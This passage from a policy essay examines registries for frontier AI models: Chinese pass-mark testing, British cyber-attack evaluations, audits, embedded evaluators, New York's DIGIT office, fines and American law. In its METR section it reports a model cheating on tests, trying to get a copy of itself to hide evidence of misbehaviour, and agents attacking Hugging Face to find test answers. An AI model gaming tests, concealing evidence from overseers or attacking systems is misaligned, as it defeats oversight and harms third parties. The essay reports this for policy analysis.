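Under the 2024 version, a company could run the assessment itself or hire an agency. If it ran the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legality all had to sign the report. A registry for frontier models should copy this rule, because managers are more careful with a document that carries their names. The 2024 version also let a company that missed a pass mark complete its report if it explained what it had tried and how it planned to meet the requirement later.

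### What a 90% pass mark proves

On the full bank of 2,000 questions, a 90% pass mark allows 200 bad answers. On the minimum sample of 1,000, it allows 100.

The pass mark applies to the average over all 31 risks, and this matters more than its level. Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 50 each on subversion, separatism, terrorism and national security. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 200 of those questions and behaved perfectly on the rest would score 90% and pass. Chinese officials would presumably notice such a model during their own tests. The same problem would arise if a Western designer added 20 questions on making pathogens to a bank of this size, since a model that gave expert help on all 20 would lose only one percentage point. Each dangerous capability therefore needs a separate score and its own limit.

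A perfect score does not prove a failure rate of zero, as with Heron 4, but it does put an upper limit on the rate. If the model gives a bad answer with probability p, it gets through n independent questions without a single failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual way to set the limit is to find the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

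A model that answers 1,000 test questions without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%. For the full Chinese bank of 2,000 questions, the figure is about 0.15%, or one failure in every 670 questions. At that rate, a million such questions would produce about 1,500 bad answers. A censor might accept that many rude or disloyal remarks, but a biosecurity official could not accept that many usable answers about pathogens. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need to ask about three million questions and find no failures.

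Even this calculation overstates the test's reliability, because it assumes that users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. People who want a forbidden answer try different wordings until one works, and then tell others.

A company that can retake the test may also pass by luck. A model whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time should fail a test with a 90% pass mark, but on 1,000 questions it would pass about one time in six. Given four attempts with new questions each time, the same model would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once. A registry that accepts test results should ask how many times the developer ran the test.

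### Forbidden answers and dangerous abilities

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot to break into a company's network. In the Chinese test, a refusal is a good answer, and the tester moves on to the next question. In a capability evaluation, the tester instead switches off the refusals, gives the model a command line and a practice network, and measures how far it gets.

The two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. A weak model that repeats insults from its training data does badly on the Chinese test, even though it is no use to a hacker. A strong model with careful safety training does very well on the Chinese test and keeps its hacking skills. Adding questions to that test would not show whether a model has such skills, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have done what it was asked.

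TC260 told companies in 2024 to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test questions or pass mark for any of these dangerous capabilities, so a company could comply without testing its model for them.

The 2025 standard drops the chapter that contained this advice. It adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and rules for models that run on phones. Its list of 31 risks still includes no test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help make a pathogen or escape its developer's control. A question about nerve gas could count under terrorism or danger to health, but the company decides whether to ask one, and a refusal counts as a pass. Chinese agencies may test for these abilities elsewhere,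 or in the sessions they do not publish, but the published standard gives outsiders no reason to assume that a model with a Chinese filing number has been tested for them.

### The British tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, used the other kind of test in April 2026 to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that the company had restricted to selected partners. In the main test, the testers gave the model access to a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" and told it to attack. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

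Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems.

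The AI Security Institute then received a newer version of the same model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 successes with anything from about 26% to 88%. Two models that each succeed about 45% of the time would differ by 3 or more successes about one time in four. The jump from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, but the success on "Cooling Tower" strengthens the case.

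Three successes are still more than enough for a registry, because a single completed attack shows that a model has the ability, at least on a network like this one. Officials can therefore list a model as dangerous after a small test. They would need far more testing to remove it from the list, since even two thousand refusals cannot show that the ability is absent.

The April and May versions had the same name, and the company had not launched a new product in between. A registry entry for "Claude Mythos Preview" with the April result would have been out of date within weeks, which is a good reason to attach every test result to an exact version.

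### Why a capability test can mislead

The institute's practice networks had no defenders, and its tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. This makes the networks easier targets than a well-run company's network, and the institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended one.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. A test measures only what the tester gets out of the model, and a tester with little time, poor tools or a small budget gets less, a problem specialists call weak elicitation. On its networks, the institute let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving when the model reached the limit. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, it allows only 2.5 million tokens and gives the model simple supporting software so that it can compare models from different years. It acknowledges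 that these results understate what models can do.

Fixed test conditions suit a government that wants to track a trend, but a government that wants to know the worst a model could do should spend as much on testing as a serious attacker would. In either case, the registry entry has to state the testing budget, because otherwise a developer could get a reassuring score by stopping early.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. The institute expects only six of its shorter tasks to take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the low limit. After that, the test could show that a model was at least this good, but not how much better it was.

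METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored these attempts.

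| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had supplied.

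The standard method suits someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work. A security official should be less comfortable with it, because a model that breaks into the test to find the answers has shown some ability to break into systems, even though it failed the programming task. Thirteen days after METR published its post, agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol began attacking Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to another test. METR's description of the cheating was a better warning than any of its three estimates. A filing should therefore report what the model did when it cheated, as well as how the testers scored it.

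Models may also recognise that they are in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI told it of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI was catching and reporting such behaviour. If a future model behaved much better, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. This argument is reasonable, but it makes test results hard for an official to interpret, since both bad and good behaviour can be grounds for concern. METR says that tests before release cannot settle the question, and that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

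Other specialists are also cautious about test results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to make results informative outside the exact settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, adds that evaluations are less accurate for a group of agents than for a single model. The Hugging Face attack involved such a group.

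### Who should do the checking

Because testing the model has these limits, it helps to have other ways to check a filing. The table gives a rough guide to how well each one works for different problems with a filing.

| Fault in the filing | Outside test of the model | Audit of records | Evaluators inside the company | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test score | Yes, on the same version | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
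| Best of many results, reported as the only one | Probably, because a repeat would score differently | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes | Possibly |
| Dangerous ability that the developer never tested for | Yes, if the testers look for it | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Safeguards removed since the filing | At the next test | At the next audit | Yes, while they are there | Possibly |
| Internal model missing from the registry | No | Possibly | Yes, if their access covers it | Possibly |

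Government testers do not depend on the developer for their income, and they can keep what they learn about weapons secret, but their weakness is limited access to the model. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act deals with this better than China's test accounts do. It lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Article 92 allows the Commission to investigate particular cases but does not require anyone to test each new model.

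**Audits.** Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large frontier developers to pay private auditors for an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and, according to Wilson Sonsini, must get all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

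An auditor with the full logs could quickly find an invented score, or the 39 results that a developer left out. But in a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised. If the developer promised only weak tests in its safety framework, the auditor can confirm that it ran them all and still learn little about the model.

A reviewer who is free to judge the reasoning can do more. In May, METR (2026) used some unpublished material to review part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR did not need to test a model to find these problems. Illinois would get more from its audits if it asked auditors to judge the reasoning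 in the same way.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders work in their offices, on very different terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic in October 2026. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, lawyers' correspondence, model architecture and a few similar categories. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but it cannot veto METR's conclusions. If METR thinks the redactions go too far, it can say so publicly.

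OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering model versions, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company often approves the individual evaluators and chooses which employees they may talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat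 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

The visits are also short. Apollo has four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. If a developer produces a new version every month, Transluce will see one or two.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also short of time. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A legislature that wants real checks has to pay for enough people to read the evidence.

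Money and contracts affect what evaluators can say. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, but confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

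OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on unpublished information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Companies have a fair case for protecting trade secrets, and a registry could protect them by receiving the full report in confidence and letting the company redact only the public version. That way, no developer could keep a finding from the government.

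An employee may be the only person willing to tell officials that a registry entry is false or a model is missing. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee monthly and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also use a hotline at the state attorney general's office. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

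This protection should extend to conversations with evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an evaluator working inside a company learns much less if its employees will not talk. New York could fix its omission with a short amendment that protects employees who give information about a registered developer to DIGIT or to an evaluator.

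## Deciding whether the registry can stop a release

If testers or auditors find that a model is dangerous, the authority needs to know whether it can keep the model off the market. A registry can only record the finding, unless the law or officials' practice makes registration more like a licence. Specialists disagree about whether this has happened in China.

### Registration or licence

Bit Wise presents two accounts of registration. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that lawyers have observed many AI firms now only registering their security assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence before launch. Sheehan writes that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

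If Zhang is right, a government that copies China will get little power over dangerous models. But if Sheehan is right, Chinese officials decide which models the public may use and could one day use that power against a model that helps people make pathogens.

Chinese law distinguishes registration from licensing. Sheehan explains that the state registers construction projects, published books and even the colour of each car, mostly just to have a record. Owners of non-commercial websites register, while owners of commercial ones need a licence. The drafters of the 2022 algorithm rules could therefore have required a licence, but they chose registration.

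The 2024 interviews suggest that Zhang and Sheehan are each right about different filings. Zhang's account fits companies that need only the algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. It also fits the local registration of apps built on someone else's filed model, which made up 43% of the entries in the CAC's November 2026 count. Sheehan's account fits the generative AI filing, which a company must also complete if it offers its own model to the public as a chatbot. Officials try the model before release and can keep it offline, so this filing is close to a licence.

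Unlike a licensing system, the registry never leads to a formal refusal, because officials keep sending the company back to adjust its model. This may be worse for the company than a refusal, which has a date and usually reasons that the company can challenge. A company in its fourth round of adjustments has no decision to challenge and cannot tell its investors when it will launch. If it produces a new version every month and the rounds take half a year, the version that officials accept could be six versions old. The process suits officials because they can hold back a release without having to justify a refusal.

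The evidence is good but not conclusive. Bit Wise spoke to only a few lawyers, and Sheehan commented on a draft of its article, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The practice may also have become less strict since then, as the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to improve the filing process for large models and reduce what it costs companies. But the sources agreed that officials test public models before launch and can delay them, which is the most important finding for anyone designing a registry.

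### How a filing became an approval

Sheehan finds no explicit change to the registration process in the generative AI rules of 2023, but officials began to handle filings differently. Under the 2022 rules they could reject a filing only if it was incomplete. Now they withheld acceptance while they discussed with each company whether its model was safe enough. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." A draft standard with specific tests came in October 2023.

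A registry can therefore become stricter without a new statute if companies must file before they can operate and officials are free to decide when a filing is complete.

People who worry about dangerous capabilities may see this as useful groundwork. Chinese agencies signed their deep-synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, without anticipating how powerful or popular such products would be. But the CAC already had a filing system and a list of companies, so it could add demands within months. Its staff also had a lot to learn. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that at one meeting, CAC officials understood so little of the technical detail that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors. Hadfield and colleagues likewise call registration a foundation for later licensing of particular uses, such as helping to run a power grid.

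The same history can also be read as showing that officials imposed controls without debate. Chinese regulations are debated at length before they take effect. According to Sheehan, the drafters may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and they circulate the text among ministries and publish a draft for comment. In 2023 this process produced a final text milder than the draft, but companies then had to go through repeated rounds of tests that no article of the regulation describes. Officials can relax an unwritten rule as quietly as they introduced it, so even someone who wants strict control should dislike this.

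The second reading is stronger for a democracy. A legislature can get most of the CAC's speed by deciding in advance who may turn the filing requirement into an approval requirement, which dangerous capabilities it may cover, and how long the change can last before lawmakers must confirm it. It should also provide that a filing counts as accepted after a fixed number of days unless the office states in writing what is missing.

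In the New York State Senate's text, section 1428 of New York's law sets no deadline for DIGIT to accept a disclosure statement and no grounds for rejecting it. A determined official could keep asking for more information and treat the statement as incomplete, much as the CAC did, but would have far less leverage because the fines are small and the developer could go to court.

### Fines and bans

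After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also collect any unpaid share of the office's running costs. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register, so a full year of daily fines, or $365,000, would be less than 0.073% of a registrant's revenue.

Section 1427, published by the New York State Senate as *Violations* (2026), lets the attorney general seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), which seems to be an earlier version,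 allowed up to $10 million for some violations.

McKernon and colleagues warned in 2024 that fixed fines would be hard to set for an industry that includes both small academic teams and very rich companies. They recommended a percentage of annual turnover or a daily fine, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. In 2009 Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, about 4.6% of its turnover, after promoting drugs for uses outside their registration.

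| Penalty | Company with revenue of $500 million | Company with revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New York's daily fine for a full year, $365,000 | 0.073% of revenue | 0.004% |
| New York's maximum for a first violation, $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| New York's maximum for a later violation, $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| A fine of 4% of turnover | $20 million | $400 million |

New York would have to charge the smaller company about $55,000 a day, and the larger one about $1.1 million a day, to match a fine of 4% of annual turnover. But a turnover-based fine is weak against a start-up that has raised a lot of money and sold little. At 4%, a company with turnover of $50 million would pay $2 million, even if it had just spent $140 million on a training run. A legislature could set the maximum at a percentage of turnover or of the cost of training, whichever is greater.

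New York's penalties also give developers less incentive to be accurate in the registry than in public statements. A developer that leaves a false entry in the registry for a year owes $365,000, while one misleading public statement can cost it $1 million. If DIGIT adds questions about dangerous capabilities to the form, false answers to the most important questions could carry the smallest penalty. A court might decide that the disclosure statement is one of the documents a developer must "transmit", in which case the larger penalties would apply too. The legislature should clarify which penalties apply before the question reaches a court.

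None of these fines stops a release. If a developer ran a frontier model without a current statement, the attorney general could perhaps seek a court order under the state's general law against persistent illegality in business, but the developer could end the case by filing the statement. The registration duty can therefore at most stop a developer that refuses to register, not one that registers and releases a dangerous model.

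The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues would go much further, although they present it as a light measure. It would ban the deployment or use of unregistered models and make removal from the registry the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. Together, these rules would let the authority take a model off the market.

McKernon and colleagues worked out how the ban might operate. Each registered model would have an identifier in a public database, and its developer would receive a digital certificate like those that secure websites. A phone maker adding an AI assistant to its phones, for example, would look up the model and ask the developer to guarantee in the contract that the model was registered. If the phone maker skipped these steps and used an unregistered model, it would face a fine proportional to its turnover and the scale of use. The duty could begin 6 to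 12 months after the registry opened, to give customers time to learn about it. McKernon and colleagues would not prosecute ordinary users. Their precedents include the requirements that banks check their customers' identities and that American employers check that their workers may work in the country. Chinese app stores already make similar checks of AI filings.

This would probably work better than New York's fines, and it would cost the state less because customers do much of the checking. Whether it amounts to a licence depends on the grounds for removal. If the authority can remove a model only because its filing is missing or false, an honest developer has little to fear. A power to remove models because they are dangerous is a licensing power, and lawmakers should debate it as one.

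The ban does not cover models for internal use, and it is hard to enforce against people who have already downloaded a model's weights. Officials would also hesitate to remove a model that hospitals and banks rely on. A power to suspend new sales while existing customers look for a replacement would be easier to use.

### What American law allows

The CAC can get a Chinese company to comply by hinting at what it wants, because the company will need the agency's goodwill for its next filing and for everything its users post in the meantime. The company can sue an agency in principle, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, as the CAC does. American officials also use informal pressure, as the voluntary accord of September 2026 shows, but a developer that ignores it can still release its model. If an agency tries to stop the release, the developer can ask a court to intervene.

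A developer's lawyers would probably raise free speech first. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect judges to see a law that requires approval before a model's release as an administrative prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak or publish. Courts accept such rules if they contain four safeguards, but China's generative AI filing would be hard to reconcile with any of them.

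| Safeguard | China's generative AI filing | What an American approval law could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval and denial | A published standard for the company's own tests, but not for the officials' tests | A short list of dangerous capabilities, with a limit for each |
| A prompt decision | Repeated rounds, with no known limit | A deadline, after which the developer may release the model |
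| Review by a court | No formal refusal to challenge | A written decision with reasons |
| The government must justify a denial | The company must satisfy the officials | Test results that show the model exceeds a limit |

The last safeguard fits what tests can show. A government could use a few successful test attacks as proof in court that a model has a dangerous ability, but any developer would struggle to comply with a law that required it to prove its model lacks one.

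Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat AI models as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They doubt that the weights qualify, because weights only instruct a machine. They rely mainly on a 1990s case in which a programmer challenged the government's requirement that he get a licence to export his encryption program. Courts sided with him, partly because the code was a way of communicating research, but the ruling never became binding precedent.

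The Chinese tests would be hard to defend under American law because they judge political content. A test for help with biological weapons might also count as a restriction on content, and the government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could do so. They cite a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was imminent. They may be too optimistic, since they favour restricting dangerous models and a judge may be harder to persuade about a harm that has not yet happened.

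Requiring only registration is legally safer, because it doesn't hold back publication. Mark and Scher cite a case in which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld a requirement that people who marketed trading-advice software register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The court did not treat that software as speech, so a developer could argue that a language model is different.

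Administrative law would stop a federal agency from turning a filing requirement into an approval requirement, as the CAC did. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges have not deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute. An agency whose statute mentioned only filing could hardly persuade a court that Congress had also meant it to approve models. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to restrict frontier models in general.

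Hadfield and colleagues thought in 2023 that existing federal law might be enough to start a registry. That is still arguable, but the argument doesn't extend to stopping a release. President Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies. Mark and Scher accept that a generous reading of the act might cover reports from computing providers about large training runs. They see no basis in it for stopping a release, and they consider the act too risky to rely on, even though nobody had challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

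Even with full authority from Congress, an agency would be slow to make rules. A significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and then up to another 90 days in final review. These steps can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A developer that produces a new version every month would produce eight in that time. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from White House review. Agencies can also skip public comment for good cause, such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly.

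DIGIT is a state office, so it does not have to follow the federal rule-making procedure, but the First Amendment still applies to New York, and DIGIT's decisions can be challenged in court. Congress could also pre-empt, or override, the state's law. The FRONTIER Act originally limited state rules in this way, and Representative Trahan's revision would soften those limits. The CAC does not face this risk because the provincial offices carry out a national system.

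### Private certification instead of compulsion

A government that cannot easily force developers to accept safety checks can offer them an incentive instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who voluntarily accept outside checks receive protection from certain lawsuits.

The government would set up a commission to license private certifiers. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and run yearly audits of the developers it certifies. If a customer of a certified developer used the model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could not win damages from the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew the certificate.

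Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would discourage this by making each developer's protection depend on its certifier keeping its licence. Suppose companies A and B both pick a lax certifier, and B's model then causes a major harm. If the commission finds that the certifier was negligent, it can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its protection along with B. This gives A a reason to choose a stricter certifier from the start, but it also means that the commission would punish a company that had done nothing wrong. If one certifier covered half the industry, the commission might never be willing to revoke its licence.

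Protection from claims over misuse could be worth much more to a developer than avoiding New York's fines. A company that expected $50 million in claims would value the protection at more than a hundred times the $365,000 in fines it might pay for a year without registering. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that stayed out could release its model without permission, which mostly removes the prior-restraint problem.

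Ball would have certifiers examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally. But developers would still be liable for what their own models do without a customer's involvement, such as an internal model that escapes and harms outsiders. OpenAI would therefore have had no protection from claims over the attack on Hugging Face. This seems right, since OpenAI, unlike its customers, could have prevented the attack.

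Under this arrangement, victims of misuse would lose their claim against the party most able to compensate them. Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses, and that by most estimates only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. He also offers milder versions, in which the protection would apply only to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, or courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

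A harder problem is that the developer with the most dangerous model can decline certification. It would then face the ordinary risk of lawsuits, which may do little to deter it if courts rarely hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes. The certifier cannot stop a release either, since it can only withdraw the protection from lawsuits.

For this reason, certification works better alongside a compulsory registry than in place of one. Ball took much of his scheme from a paper on regulatory markets by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield, who also helped design the registry proposals of 2023 and 2024, so the two ideas fit together easily. The registration form could ask each developer whether it holds a certificate, from which certifier and since when. Officials would then know which companies had stayed out and could start their own enquiries with them.

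## Deciding who reads the filings and who else may see them

Officials can make enquiries like these only if they understand the answers, and China's regulator has not always understood them. Sheehan and Du cited the meeting at which ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors, and suggested that the CAC might lack the in-house expertise to understand the filings it was starting to collect.

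One meeting from 2022 or earlier is weak evidence about the CAC today. But metaphors are risky for any regulator, because the company chooses them. A platform could truthfully compare its algorithm to a librarian who remembers what each reader has borrowed, and an official might not think to ask whether staff can push a story to the top by hand. A better-trained official would ask, but even experts would need test results as well as explanations, because the people who build deep-learning systems often cannot explain a particular output.

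### China's growing workload

The CAC had approved 190 generative AI models by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. The latest official count, from the end of October 2026, is 1,245 services, more than six times as many. Companies completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. If every province took two months to process a filing, which Beijing says is its average, officials would have about 100 filings open at any time.

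Bit Wise's lawyer expected the CAC to reserve its thorough procedure for high-risk models. The CAC did something like this in spring 2024, when it relaxed its security assessments of data exports, partly because it could not handle all the applications. An overworked regulator may therefore end up changing who has to file. The European Commission faces a similar temptation to change its compute threshold. It would be better to set the threshold by risk and then hire enough people to read the filings.

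The CAC's delays probably come from deciding what a company must change and waiting for it to do so, since reading the answers seems to require few staff. As a rough calculation, suppose officials put 1,000 questions to each model, need a minute to judge each answer and go through three rounds. One filing then takes 50 hours, and 50 filings a month take 2,500 hours. That is the work of about 16 full-time staff, which is few for a country with around 30 provincial cyberspace offices.

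Practitioners disagree about how the CAC divides the work with provincial officials. Some say provincial officials test the models themselves, which would spread the work widely but might subject a company in one province to stricter testing than its rival in another. Others say the provinces only forward the papers, in which case every filing has to pass through Beijing.

Better filings can also save officials time. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Launches First Algorithm Registration Center, Strengthening AI and Data Regulation* describes a centre that opened in western Beijing in July 2024 and, among other services, advises companies on their filings for language models. A frontier registry could usefully offer such advice, but it should do so itself. Beijing's local government set up the centre with partners that include Huawei, which develops its own AI models, so a company seeking help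 may worry about showing its drafts to a competitor.

### Fewer filings that are harder to read

A registry of frontier models might cover only a dozen developers. Suppose each files four full entries a year, and three specialists spend two weeks on each entry. The 48 entries would take 288 person-weeks, or a year's work for six or seven people.

People qualified to read these filings are much harder to find than content reviewers. A CAC tester can usually recognise a forbidden answer by reading it, but someone who reads Heron 4's entry has to judge whether ten attempts per task were enough, and what it means that the results were still improving when the testers stopped. The team needs people who have run capability evaluations, security specialists, and a biologist whom the state can trust with details about pathogens. The developers want to hire the same people and can pay them far more.

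On 21 September 2026, New York Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a lawyer named Marc Gilman, as deputy director. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that Gilman used to head compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. He is a sensible first choice for an office that had to open a portal within two months and may soon have to write rules, but he will need colleagues who can assess model tests.

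According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, Department of Financial Services staff with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act before Gilman arrived, and the state planned to add more full-time staff in the following weeks and months. They may not be able to concentrate on frontier models for long, because the state describes DIGIT as a central body for digital safety in general, with large frontier developers as only its first task, according to a press release on EIN Presswire.

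The budget seems adequate for a small expert team, so recruitment is more likely to be the problem than money. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* reports that the state set aside $10.4 million for the act's computer systems and staff, but doesn't say how large the office would eventually be. If half of this went on staff who cost $250,000 a year each, New York could employ about 20 people.

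The developers will pay for the office through the annual charge. If 12 of them shared $10.4 million equally, each would owe about $870,000, more than twice the maximum fine for a year without registering. Later charges may be smaller, since some of the computer systems are presumably a one-time expense. The New York State Senate's text calls for "pro rata shares" but does not define the proportion. An equal split would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.17% of it, and one with $10 billion less than 0.01%, so a charge proportional to revenue would be fairer. Either way, the state collects the money and chooses the staff, which makes DIGIT's readers more independent than auditors a developer hires and pays directly.

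Timing will also be a problem for DIGIT, because current guidance makes every developer's summary of internal-use risks due on the same day, 30 days after the quarter ends. If one specialist spends a week on each of 12 summaries, they won't start the last one for almost three months. In the earlier example, DIGIT might not read until January about the capability the developer discovered in July. A specialist should skim all the summaries on the day they arrive and start with any that mention a new dangerous capability. DIGIT could also invite developers to request different filing dates, which the act allows.

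Reports from the public could take up more time than those from developers. Anyone may report a suspected critical safety incident to DIGIT, and thousands of people might do so after a widely reported attack. The act requires the office to review developers' reports but makes reviewing the public's optional. That is reasonable for a small staff, provided somebody at least sorts the public's reports, because one could come from an employee who knows about a missing model. Attorney General Letitia James has a separate portal for whistleblowers in the technology industry, and on 17 November she announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review. Her staff and DIGIT's will need a quick way to compare the reports they receive.

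### Borrowing experts from universities

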